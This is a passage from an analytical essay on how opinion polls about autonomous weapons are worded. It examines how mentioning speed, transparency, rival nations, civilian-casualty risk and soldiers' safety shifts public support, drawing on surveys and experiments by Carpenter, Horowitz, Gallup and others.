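Carpenter and a colleague, Kevin Young, later examined the label again, along with the influence of science fiction. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, they describe asking 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen, including some featuring killer robots. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards. Neither the label nor the order had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the questions about films came first. The article links the result on labels to Carpenter's earlier analysis. If both used the same 1,000 people, the result isn't independent confirmation.

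### What to check in a question

General survey questions often leave out many details about the weapon. *Adopting AI* (2023) asked how supportive people would be if technology advanced to the point where autonomous weapons that "require no input from humans after activation" could target and fire. The wording specifies the human role after activation, but respondents had to imagine the rest, including the target.

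The target could be an incoming missile, an empty vehicle, a soldier or a house where a suspect is staying. "Enemy units" covers at least two of these. If a question doesn't specify the target, a result about "autonomous weapons" may combine answers from people who pictured an air-defence battery with answers from people who pictured a manhunt. The enemy's identity may matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the US, Brazil, Germany and China that found no significant difference between a terrorist group and an aggressive state as the opponent.

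Some questions describe AI that kills directly, and others describe AI that contributes to killing indirectly. Software that lists targets for air strikes doesn't fire anything, but people may die in the strikes it helps to plan. Its average rating of 5.05 was much closer to the rating for the jamming drones than to the rating for automatic defence. That rating is evidence about planning tools and doesn't show that people accept AI that kills.

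It also matters who initiates the attack. In the Nigerian scenario, a commander orders one strike on a suspected camp, and the program picks the target within that mission. The automatic defence system responds to whatever it detects, perhaps months after someone switched it on. Both fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the commander has made a much more specific decision than the person who switched on the defence system.

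The last thing to check is whether the person approves each attack, supervises, or does nothing once the system is running. None of the questions in this section clearly describes a supervisor, and the phrase "require no input" would fit even a supervised system, one with a human "on the loop." Opposition to weapons with no human involved therefore can't be read as opposition to supervised ones. Specifying in the question what happens if the operator does nothing can remove most of the doubt about the person's role.

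## Adding speed and transparency to the question

A question can describe the weapon and the operator's job exactly and still omit the drawback of keeping the operator, which in air defence is mostly delay. Crews have plenty of time to respond to some attacks and almost none to respond to others, so a pollster who writes only that the machine is "faster" gives respondents little idea of how much the delay matters.

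### What a human check costs in seconds

The time before impact is the distance at which the radar first detects a missile, divided by the missile's speed. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second, slightly slower than sound, and an operator needs 15 seconds to look at the screen, rule out an airliner and approve the shot. These figures don't describe any particular system.

| | Missile seen at 25 km | Missile seen at 5 km |
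|---|---|---|
| Time before impact | 83 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Time left after a 15-second check | 68 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Missile's distance after the check | 20.5 km | 0.5 km |

The battery's interceptor also needs time to reach the missile. If it averages 600 metres a second, the two close at 900 metres a second. When the radar detects the missile at 25 km, an interceptor fired after the check meets it about 14 km away, and the crew can fire again if the first shot misses. When the radar detects it at 5 km, the interceptor meets it about 330 metres from the battery, with hardly any room to steer and no time for a second shot. If the crew had fired at once, the interceptor would have met the missile 3.3 km away.

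So there is time for the 15-second check in the first case, but in the second it is close to useless. The second case is more likely when the missile flies low, because hills or the curve of the earth hide it until it is near. Higher speed has a similar effect, since a missile travelling at 900 metres a second arrives in 28 seconds even if it is seen 25 km away.

The number of missiles matters too. If six missiles appear together at 25 km and one operator checks them in turn, the first five checks take 75 of the 83 seconds, so the sixth missile lands before the operator finishes checking it.

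Armed forces accepted autonomy in some weapons long ago. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US campaign group ARI, lists weapons that have had autonomous modes for years, including the Phalanx gun that protects ships at close range, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles. People answering a poll about automatic missile defence are therefore judging something that already exists, though few of them may know it.

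Delay is also harder to accept in war than elsewhere, because nobody can impose the same delay on an enemy. Keith Dear, a former British intelligence officer, made the comparison with finance to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). Automated trading has "speed bumps", deliberate delays that guard against errors. Even a millisecond's delay is said to cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars a year if its competitors don't have one, but a financial regulator can impose the same delay on every firm.

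Lost communication is another reason to remove the human, besides speed. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. A jammed drone that has to wait for approval may never get it, so a survey question that says human approval only slows the attack would misdescribe the choice. The article also reports that UK defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and it includes a chart of public views on AI and humans in weapons in the five countries that POLITICO polled.

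### Whether a hurried approval is still control

The operator facing six missiles could save time by approving all six shots at once. On paper, a human would still be in the loop. Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, call this kind of group approval "bundling" in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, and they expect it to become common in intense, AI-assisted warfare.

Hill and Gerras argue that more sensors and autonomous systems produce more decisions, each of which has to be made sooner. People become the bottleneck, and they cannot extend the deadlines. Some will ask for help, but everyone else is overloaded too, and giving up goes against military culture, so they improvise. Besides bundling, Hill and Gerras describe two other ways of improvising: accepting the machine's recommendations without proper scrutiny, and changing the system's settings without permission, for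 example so that fewer decisions need a human. In each case the machine makes decisions that people officially make, and the delay remains.

The essay's main evidence comes from Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user said they spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said 36,000 more targets were waiting.

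This testimony supports the claim about deference better than the claim about speed. The officer had to decide within 20 seconds because the list was long and the organisation wanted to get through it quickly, not because a missile was incoming. Commanders can change both the length of the list and the pace. The task was also harder, and the value of a human check depends on what the person has to find out as well as on the time available. Fifteen seconds may be enough to see that a radar track is too fast for an airliner, but 20 seconds is very little time to judge whether a person is a lawful target and who else might be in the building.

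Defenders of automatic systems reply that humans can keep control without approving each shot. *Executive Summary of the Series*, from the US analytics company Lone Star Analysis, takes this view of "meaningful human control", a phrase common in the legal and diplomatic debate. It interprets the principle as allowing a state to hand military action to computers as long as humans set the computers' limits and those limits comply with the law. On this reading, an officer exercises control by setting a battery's limits before any missile appears, when there is no time pressure.

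ARI also argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, so the military should certify the design before it awards a contract. Courtney Bowman of the software company Palantir told the Lords committee that designers can work out the right moment for a human to step in. For the battery, that could mean firing automatically at anything first detected within 8 km and waiting for approval otherwise.

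The reply works for missiles that match what the officer expected. It is weaker for surprises, such as a damaged aircraft whose low, fast approach fits the profile of a missile. If Hill and Gerras are right that crews change settings under pressure, the limits can also erode, just as individual approvals do.

Given this dispute, "a human stays in control" in a poll question can mean that an operator properly reviews the decision, that the operator reacts by reflex, or that people set the weapon's limits in advance. Respondents who favour human control are probably picturing the review. If they read that the operator has 2 seconds to act, some might change their answer, and others might conclude that the battery should have had a better radar to give the operator more time.

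### What people chose when the question was about missiles

Lone Star polled the public about missile attacks in 2023 and again in 2024, shortly after Iran had fired a large number of missiles at Israel. According to Lone Star's *The Citizen's View of "Meaningful Human Control"* (2024), 6,100 people in Japan, Germany, the UK and the US answered questions about hypothetical attacks.

Respondents accepted computer assistance more readily than computer autonomy, and their resistance varied with the scenario. They were more willing to let a computer act without human oversight in self-defence. They were "overwhelmingly unwilling" to let AI choose targets without human intervention.

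The company then asked people to pick one policy for all the scenarios. The most common choice overall was one in which human action "guides the computer" but the computer makes the fast decisions by itself. Japanese respondents alone favoured letting a human act on each major decision. The least common choice was a computer that makes all the decisions, using AI that humans may not be able to understand.

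The winning option suggests that many people want both speed and human control, with a person directing the system and the machine handling whatever is too quick for a person. A question with only two answers, such as the one in the five-country poll, doesn't offer them that choice. Some will pick human control, some will pick AI, and others will decline to choose.

American attitudes to cars follow the same pattern. Lone Star cites an AAA survey in which only 9 percent said they would trust a self-driving car, although most drivers favoured automatic emergency braking. Lone Star attributes this to a preference for AI that assists drivers over AI that replaces them. But in an emergency, the car brakes without waiting for the driver's consent. It acts alone for a second or so during a journey that a person directs, which is very close to the policy most respondents chose for missiles.

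There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these polls. Lone Star paid for them and published them on its own website. The article gives the wording of three policy options but no percentages for them, and it omits the scenarios and the method of recruiting respondents. Respondents had four or five options, so the most common choice could have drawn well under half the sample. The word "guides" is also vague, since it could mean setting limits in advance or watching and being ready to intervene.

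The article gives the differences between countries only in outline. Japanese respondents were the most favourable to computer autonomy. Americans were net negative in both years and the most sceptical group in 2024. British opinion moved from negative to nearly neutral, and German opinion from sceptical to net positive, which Lone Star thinks may reflect Russia's attacks on Ukraine. If the 6,100 people were spread evenly over four countries and two rounds, each sample had about 760 people and a margin of error of about 3.5 points. A change between rounds would then need to be about 5 points to stand out from chance, and the company doesn't say how large the German change was.

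The least popular option combined a computer that makes *all* the decisions with AI that people may not understand. Either part could have put respondents off, so the option's unpopularity doesn't establish Lone Star's further conclusion that people deeply mistrust unexplainable AI, whatever they think about autonomy.

### Three ways to state speed

Pollsters can describe the same battery's speed as an advantage of the machine, as a drawback of involving a human, or in terms of what waiting could lead to. The examples in this table could all be true at once.

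| Speed as | Example | What respondents have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's benefit | "The automatic system fires within 2 seconds." | How long a person would take, and whether the difference matters |
| The human's cost | "Waiting for an operator's approval delays the shot by 15 seconds." | Whether 15 seconds is long in this situation |
| A consequence | "If the battery waits for approval, about one missile in ten gets through." | How much harm one missile does, and whether to believe the figure |

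Telling respondents that the machine is faster may change few minds because many people already assume it. *How do people feel about AI?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain in late 2022. About half answered questions on autonomous weapons. Of those, 50 percent picked speed from a list of possible benefits, yet 71 percent said the weapons concerned them. Evidently, many people believed the weapons would be faster and were still worried about them.

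The second wording can backfire because people judge a decision partly by how long it takes. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, varied response times in seven studies with 1,928 participants. People judged an algorithm's slower predictions less accurate and were less willing to rely on them, but they judged a human's slower predictions more accurate. A sentence about the battery operator's 15 seconds, which the pollster means as a drawback, might therefore make the operator sound careful to some respondents.

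Those participants were judging predictions, not missile defence, where a late answer is useless however careful. The result for algorithms may also depend on the setting, or may be changing as people get used to chatbots. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes a study suggesting that people can take a slower AI response as a sign of quality. A pollster can't safely assume that calling a machine "fast" will make respondents view it more favourably.

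The third wording comes closest to a real trade-off question because it gives respondents something they can weigh. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) used it to study welfare benefits in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, a survey of 3,249 people in the US and the UK. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, participants considered whether they would accept faster decisions by a machine if it wrongly rejected more claims. The public generally tolerated a small loss of accuracy for shorter waits, but people who received benefits, and would suffer the wrongful rejections, were less willing to do so. The average in a poll about weapons may also hide the views of the people most exposed to the outcome, such as those who live near an air base.

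Stating a consequence, such as "one missile in ten" getting through, requires an estimate that the pollster may not have, and respondents who doubt it will answer a different question from the one asked. The wording also measures how people feel about missiles getting through, not only how they feel about delay. It can easily be one-sided, because waiting for approval lets some missiles in, but firing without approval will sometimes bring down the wrong aircraft. A question that gives a number for the first risk and omits the second tilts the choice towards the machine.

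No known weapons experiment varies speed alone. The cross-national experiment from the Peace Research Center Prague varied the type of enemy and the risk of hitting the wrong target. Lone Star's polls combined the speed of a decision with a policy on who makes it. So the effect of mentioning speed in a question about human control has not been measured, nor has the difference between the three wordings. Anyone who says that people want a human involved "even when the machine is faster" can report what respondents chose, but not how many more would have chosen the human if the question hadn't mentioned speed.

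The effect probably also differs between people. Someone who only doubts that the machine works might change their answer over 15 seconds, but someone who thinks a machine must never decide to kill has no reason to. Jungherr and colleagues built their scale of opposition to lethal autonomy to capture moral objections that don't depend on how well a weapon performs. They note that studying opposition that does depend on performance would take questions that vary the expected performance.

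### Explaining, auditing and disclosing

Transparency here means the extent to which people can learn or understand how a system reached its decision. The word has a broader meaning in ordinary speech, so a respondent who reads that a weapon is "not fully transparent" could have at least three complaints in mind.

One way a machine's decision can lack transparency is that nobody can explain it. An explanation gives reasons a person can follow, for example, that an air-defence battery classed an object as a missile because of its speed, height and heading. Simple software with fixed rules can provide such reasons. A system that has learned from millions of radar tracks may classify objects more accurately, but even its engineers may be unable to explain its decisions.

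A system that can't explain itself can still be audited afterwards. The audit needs records of what the radar detected, which version of the software was running, what limits the officer had set and who switched the system on. Dear, speaking to the Lords committee, compared such an audit to what happens when a soldier acts badly and investigators ask whether the army selected and trained the right person. For a machine, he said, they would ask whether the officer had checked its training data and understood its parameters and orders before handing over authority.

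A third complaint is that the military keeps secret whether it uses the system at all. Disclosing this falls outside the definition above because it doesn't explain how a decision came about, but "not transparent" can easily suggest this kind of secrecy. A government might announce that it has bought an automatic battery whose reasoning nobody understands, or keep quiet about one that follows ten simple rules.

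The three also matter at different times. An operator with 17 seconds before impact has no time to read an explanation, though investigators may find it very useful a month later. In decision support, where officers might have hours to review a list of targets, an explanation can change what they approve. A question about transparency should therefore make clear who would learn what, and when.

In late 2024 the research organisation NatCen surveyed 3,513 UK adults about civilian uses of AI for the Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that 65 percent would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal to a human against its decisions, and 61 percent if they could get information on how it makes them. In welfare or lending, a rejected applicant needs the reasons in order to appeal. The victims of a mistaken missile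 strike cannot have it reversed, so explanations in war would have to serve other purposes, such as preventing a repeat or establishing who was responsible.

### Explanations against accuracy

Several studies have asked people to choose between an AI that is easier to explain and one that is more accurate. None of the studies covered here dealt with weapons. They reached opposite results, partly because of differences in wording, so they are still useful to someone writing a question about weapons.

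In the 2022 British survey, respondents first read that developers often aim for AI that decides "faster and more accurately than is possible for a human", but that explaining its decisions may not always be possible. They then picked the statement closest to their own view:

| Statement, in shortened form | Share |
|---|---|
| The most accurate decision matters more than an explanation | 10% |
| Sometimes give an explanation, even if that makes the decision less accurate | 26% |
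| Always give an explanation, even if that makes all decisions less accurate | 22% |
| Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% |

The institutes concluded that the British public values explainability above accuracy. The first three answers, which 58 percent of respondents chose, support that. Forty-eight percent of respondents wanted an explanation at least sometimes, and only 10 percent put accuracy first.

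The fourth answer, which was the most popular, belongs to a different question because it changes who decides. It also shares a fault with the five-country poll's item, since the human it offers also gives an explanation. People who want a human even if that human can't give reasons had no other answer to choose, nor did people who want reasons and think only a human can provide them. It was the leading answer among people aged 45 and over, while younger adults most often chose the answer that called for an explanation in some circumstances. NatCen found the same 31 percent for the human option two years later.

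The survey also does not separate speed from accuracy. Its introduction described AI as having both, and none of the answers mentioned speed. A respondent who cared only about a quick decision would have had to guess which answer came closest to their view.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) found the reverse in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They ran seven studies with 2,475 participants, mostly in the US. In the early studies, people rated how important it was that an AI should be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The average rating was about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 in both a US and a UK sample, and was higher when more was at stake. In another study, which varied the AI's accuracy from 60 to 90 percent, ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose.

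Participants then chose a point on a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favored accuracy, and they did so more strongly when the stakes were high, even though high stakes also made people rate explanations as more important.

The preference was modest. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the published figures imply that the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average). Because the answers were so spread out, a large minority must have leaned towards the explainable AI.

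The slider also pushed respondents toward accuracy. The machine at the explainable end was not accurate at all, which made it useless, whereas the British respondents only had to accept decisions that were "less accurate". Nussberger and colleagues note that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have inflated its value. The slider had no human option, so anyone who wanted a person to decide had to choose between two machines.

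People's preferences also vary by field after they deliberate. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* (2021), van der Veer and colleagues reported on two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate. Jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but in other fields they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more, partly because explanations help people find and correct a system's biases. Missile defence resembles healthcare in that an error can kill within minutes. A list of people to target looks more like a verdict, for which people usually expect reasons.

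Nussberger and colleagues told half of 170 participants that an AI made recommendations to a person, and the other half that it decided on the person's behalf. The two groups gave explainability similar importance. The difference was not statistically significant, although a sample that size could miss a moderate one. People may therefore object to an opaque machine even when a human has the final say.

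### Why "not fully transparent" can count against the machine

A question might offer a choice between a faster AI whose decisions are "not fully transparent" and a slower system under human control. As in the five-country poll, some people may choose human control only to avoid the lack of transparency, whatever they think about speed.

Human decisions can be opaque too. James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe spoke to the Lords committee of the "black box nature of the human mind", saying that armed forces have always accepted some risk that a soldier will not react reasonably, even though they cannot observe the soldier's thinking. An operator who approves a shot in 15 seconds may be unable to reconstruct the reasons afterwards, or may give reasons that had little to do with the decision. Yet hardly anyone would describe that operator to a respondent as "not fully transparent".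 Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, told the committee he suspected that the public would hold machines to a higher standard than people. If a survey question mentions only the machine's opacity, it introduces that double standard itself, and researchers can't tell from the answers whether respondents already held it.

Respondents may also read more into "not fully transparent" than the pollster intended. People usually assume that a detail is in a question because it matters, so they could take the phrase to mean that the machine is unreliable, or that the army or the manufacturer has something to hide. The phrase may sound like a serious warning while conveying almost no information, since hardly any complex system is fully transparent.

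The effects of mentioning speed and transparency can cancel out. Suppose 30 percent of respondents would choose the automatic battery if the question mentioned neither. Adding that the battery is faster raises the share to 38 percent, and adding that its decisions are not fully transparent lowers it back to 30. A poll with both phrases would report 30 percent, and readers might conclude that the public doesn't care about speed. To measure each phrase's effect, a pollster needs to randomly assign respondents to four groups: one that reads neither phrase, one that reads only the speed phrase, one that reads only the transparency phrase, and one that reads both.

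The phrase may reduce support for the machine only a little, or not at all. In the slider studies, people gave up explanations when the stakes were high, and a third of Germans reportedly chose AI in weapons despite the warning. But nobody has measured the phrase's effect in questions about weapons.

A pollster who can run only one version could describe both options in the same terms, saying either that investigators would have full records of the attack whether the computer or the operator made the decision, or that neither could fully explain it afterwards. Either addition makes the question longer but stops respondents from choosing the human just to get an explanation.

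## Adding military context: rivals, accuracy, soldiers' safety and the enemy

Besides speed, a survey question can give military reasons for letting a machine decide, such as that a rival already has the weapon or that a strike without it may endanger soldiers. Researchers have tested several such reasons, mostly on Americans, and the effects range from undetectable to almost 50 points.

### Horowitz's experiment

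In 2016 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an experiment that built on Carpenter's 2013 survey. One group of Americans answered a version of Carpenter's question with no added context. Others first read that autonomous weapons would protect US troops from attack, or that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were no more effective. Horowitz used a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, not a cross-section of the country.

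When the question added no context, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure, according to Carpenter's critique *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that support rose significantly when the text made the weapons look more necessary. Neither post gives the percentages for the groups that read about troops or effectiveness, but Horowitz has published the wording and data, so readers can calculate the size of the effect.

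Horowitz starts from the point that most people know little about the subject. Many respondents may have had no real opinion before the pollster asked, and the political scientist John Zaller calls such answers "non-attitudes". In a real debate, governments and campaigners would give people reasons, and an experiment can show in advance how those reasons might change opinion. Because favourable information raised support, Horowitz thought it "too early" to argue that public opposition means the weapons breach the Martens Clause. He did not claim that the public approves of them, and he took no side on a ban.

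He also objected that a question without context mixes up two opinions. Someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, and the pollster will count that as an objection to autonomy.

A student newspaper's account of a later lecture, the Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, goes further. It quotes Horowitz as saying that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that US adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. It also reports that arguments about costs and benefits raised support even among people who read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. This last result can't come from the 2016 experiment, because Horowitz wrote that it had no condition in which the weapons were definitely worse.

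### Carpenter's reply

Carpenter, writing as a scholar and not for the campaign, gave the fullest reply. She argued that including reasons in a question pushes people towards an answer, and that pollsters learn more by asking people how they feel and then inviting them to explain. She also thought the reasons in Horowitz's survey were one-sided, because respondents read about protected troops and effective weapons but not about malfunctions or massacres of civilians.

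Carpenter's deeper objection is that people can hold a view as a matter of conscience and still set it aside when an expert tells them that doing so will save lives on their own side. She compared this with public opinion on torture. Some Americans accepted torture when a question assumed that it worked, but a majority remained opposed throughout the Bush administration, even in scenarios that favoured it.

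Horowitz answered that he had deliberately chosen conditions favourable to the weapons. Carpenter had already found opposition, and Horowitz wanted to know whether it would survive a good argument for the weapons. If it had, that would have been strong evidence of a settled conviction. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of opponents, but the experiment did not test supporters. If a sentence about malfunctions would have turned as many supporters against the weapons, then support was as easily changed as opposition, and campaigners against the weapons could also gain from a fuller debate.

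Carpenter wrote that 50 percent of Horowitz's respondents stayed strongly opposed after reading the favourable context, but only 48 percent had opposed the weapons without it. On those numbers, opposition did not fall, and any new support must have come from people who had been unsure. Yet Carpenter described the respondents as "somewhat less averse" after reading the context. The 50 and 48 percent figures may come from different questions.

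Both scholars compared autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons, where context also matters a great deal. Carpenter faulted an earlier study of nuclear strikes for not measuring the effect of civilian deaths. A reader then pointed out in a comment on the post that the study had included a scenario in which a nuclear strike would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians and a conventional strike would kill 100. The nuclear strike was twice as likely to destroy its target, and 39 percent of respondents preferred it.

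Campaigners have continued to use polls that give no military context. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62 percent of respondents in 28 countries opposed the weapons, 21 percent supported them and 17 percent were not sure. On Carpenter's view, this is close to the best measure available, while on Horowitz's it records a first reaction that public debate could change. Both can be right, because a poll can accurately measure a first reaction. To show that this opposition is a settled judgement, campaigners would need evidence that it persists after people hear arguments from both sides, which neither scholar's survey tested.

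### When another country builds them first

Between 25 April and 5 May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39 percent supported the US developing "AI-enabled autonomous weapons" and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent when the question included the condition that other nations developed the weapons first.

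Much of the new support was strong. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, the share who "strongly support" development rose by 13 points to 25 percent. That leaves 27 percent somewhat in favour at first and 28 percent afterwards. Although this group's size barely changed, its members may have, with some people moving from opposition to mild support while others moved from mild to strong.

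The Axios headline names China, but both articles describe the question as being about other nations in general. Naming China might have changed more people's answers, or fewer. Vigers and Lall also slightly overstate the result when they call support conditional on other nations' going first. Thirty-nine percent supported development without that condition, and adding it raised support by a net 14 percentage points.

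Brookings, a Washington think tank, found a similar rise in an online survey of 2,000 adult internet users in August 2018. It first asked whether AI technologies should be "developed for warfare", then asked again with the condition "if we know adversaries already are developing them".

| | Without adversaries | With adversaries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 18% | 29% | +11 |
| Possibly yes | 12% | 16% | +4 |
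| Possibly no | 11% | 9% | −2 |
| Definitely no | 27% | 16% | −11 |
| Don't know or no answer | 32% | 30% | −2 |

The published list of answers gives 2 percent for "don't know" on the first question, but this must be a misprint for the 32 percent given in the text, because the other answers add up to only 68 percent. Even when the question mentioned adversaries, fewer than half of respondents were supportive. The wording also covers far more than autonomous weapons, since AI "for warfare" could include software that plans fuel deliveries.

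The Brookings survey asked the same people both questions, one after the other. Gallup also appears to have asked its second question as a follow-up, although Vigers and Lall do not describe the order. Asking the same people both questions makes it easier to rule out chance as the reason for a change in support. If 14 percent of Gallup's respondents switched to support and nobody switched away from it, the margin of error on the rise would be about 1.2 points, compared with 3.5 points if Gallup had split its sample into two random halves.

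A respondent who says no and then gets a follow-up repeating the question with one fact added can tell that the pollster thinks the fact might matter. Some will oblige by changing their answer. Others will stick to it to avoid seeming inconsistent, which would make the effect look too small. A split-ballot experiment avoids both problems because each person sees only one version.

Even with random assignment, the 14 points are only the effect of mentioning rivals, which is probably smaller than the effect of believing that rivals are developing these weapons. Many Americans may already assume that they are. In the Gallup survey, 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the US within two decades. For people who already had that in mind, the added words are just a reminder.

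*AI on the Battlefield*, a randomised study of 2,500 Americans, showed that support for developing lethal autonomous weapons rises when people learn that rivals are already developing them. Support also rose when the developers were allies, which fear of an enemy can't easily explain. An ally's programme may make the weapons seem normal, or suggest that a respectable government has examined them and found them acceptable. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people in the UK and the US who trusted the United States more also tended to support military AI more, though this is only a correlation.

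Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want their country to keep up and also want a treaty that would make keeping up unnecessary. So if most people in a poll support building the weapons if rivals do, that is poor evidence that they oppose a ban. It is also poor evidence of their views on human control, because someone who wants the US to have such a weapon may still want an officer to approve each shot.

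### Fewer civilians hit by mistake

The largest known effect comes from accuracy. In the experiment set in Nigeria, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone to the piloted one when the text compared neither errors nor responsibility. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, who ran it, assigned the 999 respondents at random to five groups of about 200. Four of the groups also read what data from previous operations had shown about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents:

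- the same risk for both drones;
- the same risk, plus a statement that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful killings;
- a modestly higher risk for the piloted drone;
- a much higher risk for the piloted drone.

The researchers kept the stated risks fairly low, because a strike likely to kill many civilians would have looked indiscriminate whoever chose the target. They drew partly on an estimate that about one in eight people killed in US drone strikes was a civilian.

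*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share who gave it divided by the share who didn't, so 7 percent is 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. Multiplying the odds by the published ratios, and turning each result back into a share, gives approximate percentages for the autonomous drone:

- same risk: 0.075 × 2.01 = 0.151, or about 13 percent
- piloted drone modestly riskier: 0.151 × 10.24 = 1.55, or about 61 percent
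- piloted drone much riskier: 1.55 × 1.24 = 1.92, or about 66 percent

With about 195 people in a group, the 61 percent has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, and the rounding of the 7 percent adds a little more. The rise from 13 to 61 percent is far too large to be chance, but the last step, from 61 to 66, could be due to chance.

In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the version with no comparison of risks and estimated the chance of hitting the wrong target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. So when a question leaves out accuracy, many people assume the piloted drone is more accurate. They may say they want a human in control because they want fewer civilian deaths.

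That can't be the whole explanation, because about 87 percent of respondents still chose the pilot when told the risks were equal. Some may not have believed the statement, but most people also seem to prefer a human for reasons unrelated to error rates. Many of them give up that preference for a modest saving in civilian lives, but about a third kept the pilot even when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians.

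The jump probably overstates how much a claim about accuracy would change opinions in a public debate. Respondents had to choose one of two drones, so they could not reject the strike, and the text gave them one clear difference between the two. Someone who only slightly preferred the pilot would switch as readily as an enthusiast for autonomy. The text also presented the risks as established fact, whereas in reality the figures would come from an army or a manufacturer and critics would dispute them.

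Carpenter's complaint about one-sidedness also applies here, since no group read that the autonomous drone was riskier. The one-sidedness matters less than in Horowitz's experiment, because most people already assumed the autonomous drone was riskier, and support could hardly have fallen much below 7 percent.

Naming accountable officers made no significant difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a rise of 5 or 6 points. In a separate sample of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but those who did were no less likely to choose it.

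A month after the main experiment, 836 of the original respondents answered questions about human dignity. They rated statements such as "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans" and considered a prison that planned to introduce an autonomous execution machine. Those who scored higher on concern for dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link depended on the risks they had read about. Many set the concern aside when the pilot was more likely to kill civilians.

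Civilian deaths carry similar weight in judgements of other weapons. In *Too Brutal for War*, Herzog (2026) showed Americans hypothetical strikes and randomly varied the expected civilian casualties, the chance of success and the type of weapon. Casualties influenced support most. The chance of success also mattered, and respondents relied heavily on the type of weapon. Some people may treat autonomous weapons as a category to avoid in the same way, which would fit the third who kept the pilot.

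### Soldiers' safety

Supporters of autonomous weapons often cite protecting soldiers even when the question doesn't mention it. When Carpenter asked people in 2013 to explain their answers, most supporters wrote about protecting America's own military, and few wrote about sparing civilians. Some respondents therefore have the benefit to soldiers in mind before they read a question that mentions it, which limits how much mentioning it can raise support.

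Soldiers' safety is also a strange argument for autonomy in particular, because the pilot of a remote-controlled drone is already out of danger. Letting the drone decide instead of the pilot saves no soldier. In the Nigerian scenario, both drones kept the UN troops out of danger, and hardly anyone chose the autonomous one without a further reason. In Arai and Matsumoto's Japanese survey, too, remote-controlled weapons had somewhat more support than autonomous ones.

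Autonomy protects soldiers only where remote control fails, for example when jamming cuts the link to a drone or when missiles arrive faster than a crew can deal with them. If pollsters tell people that autonomous weapons "protect our troops" without naming the alternative, people may compare the weapons with an infantry assault. Their apparent support for autonomy could then be support for any weapon with nobody on board.

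Many studies have found that people are more willing to support military action when drones remove the risk to their own side. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that those studies may overstate the effect, because the choice of weapon depends on the kind of conflict. Someone who reads that the president has sent drones may picture a small raid, while someone who reads about ground troops may picture a long war. Their answers then reflect the conflict they pictured as well as the weapon. Pollsters can reduce this problem by describing the same mission, enemy and expected outcome in both versions of the question.

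"More effective", the other advantage in Horowitz's experiment, has a similar fault. Respondents could take it to mean faster, more accurate or more likely to win, and accuracy alone can have a very large effect on support.

### The enemy, and four countries compared

Most experiments on autonomous weapons have surveyed Americans, and many have used terrorists as the target. People may approve of almost anything aimed at terrorists, so the Nigerian scenario, with its Boko Haram camp, could have made autonomy look more acceptable than it would be in a war between states.

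In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Anja Dahlmann joined the team from the Nigerian experiment for this preregistered study. The researchers varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was terrorists or a hostile state. According to the summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, which Smetana heads, information about risk moved opinion in a similar way in all four countries, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Support was higher overall in China than in the other three.

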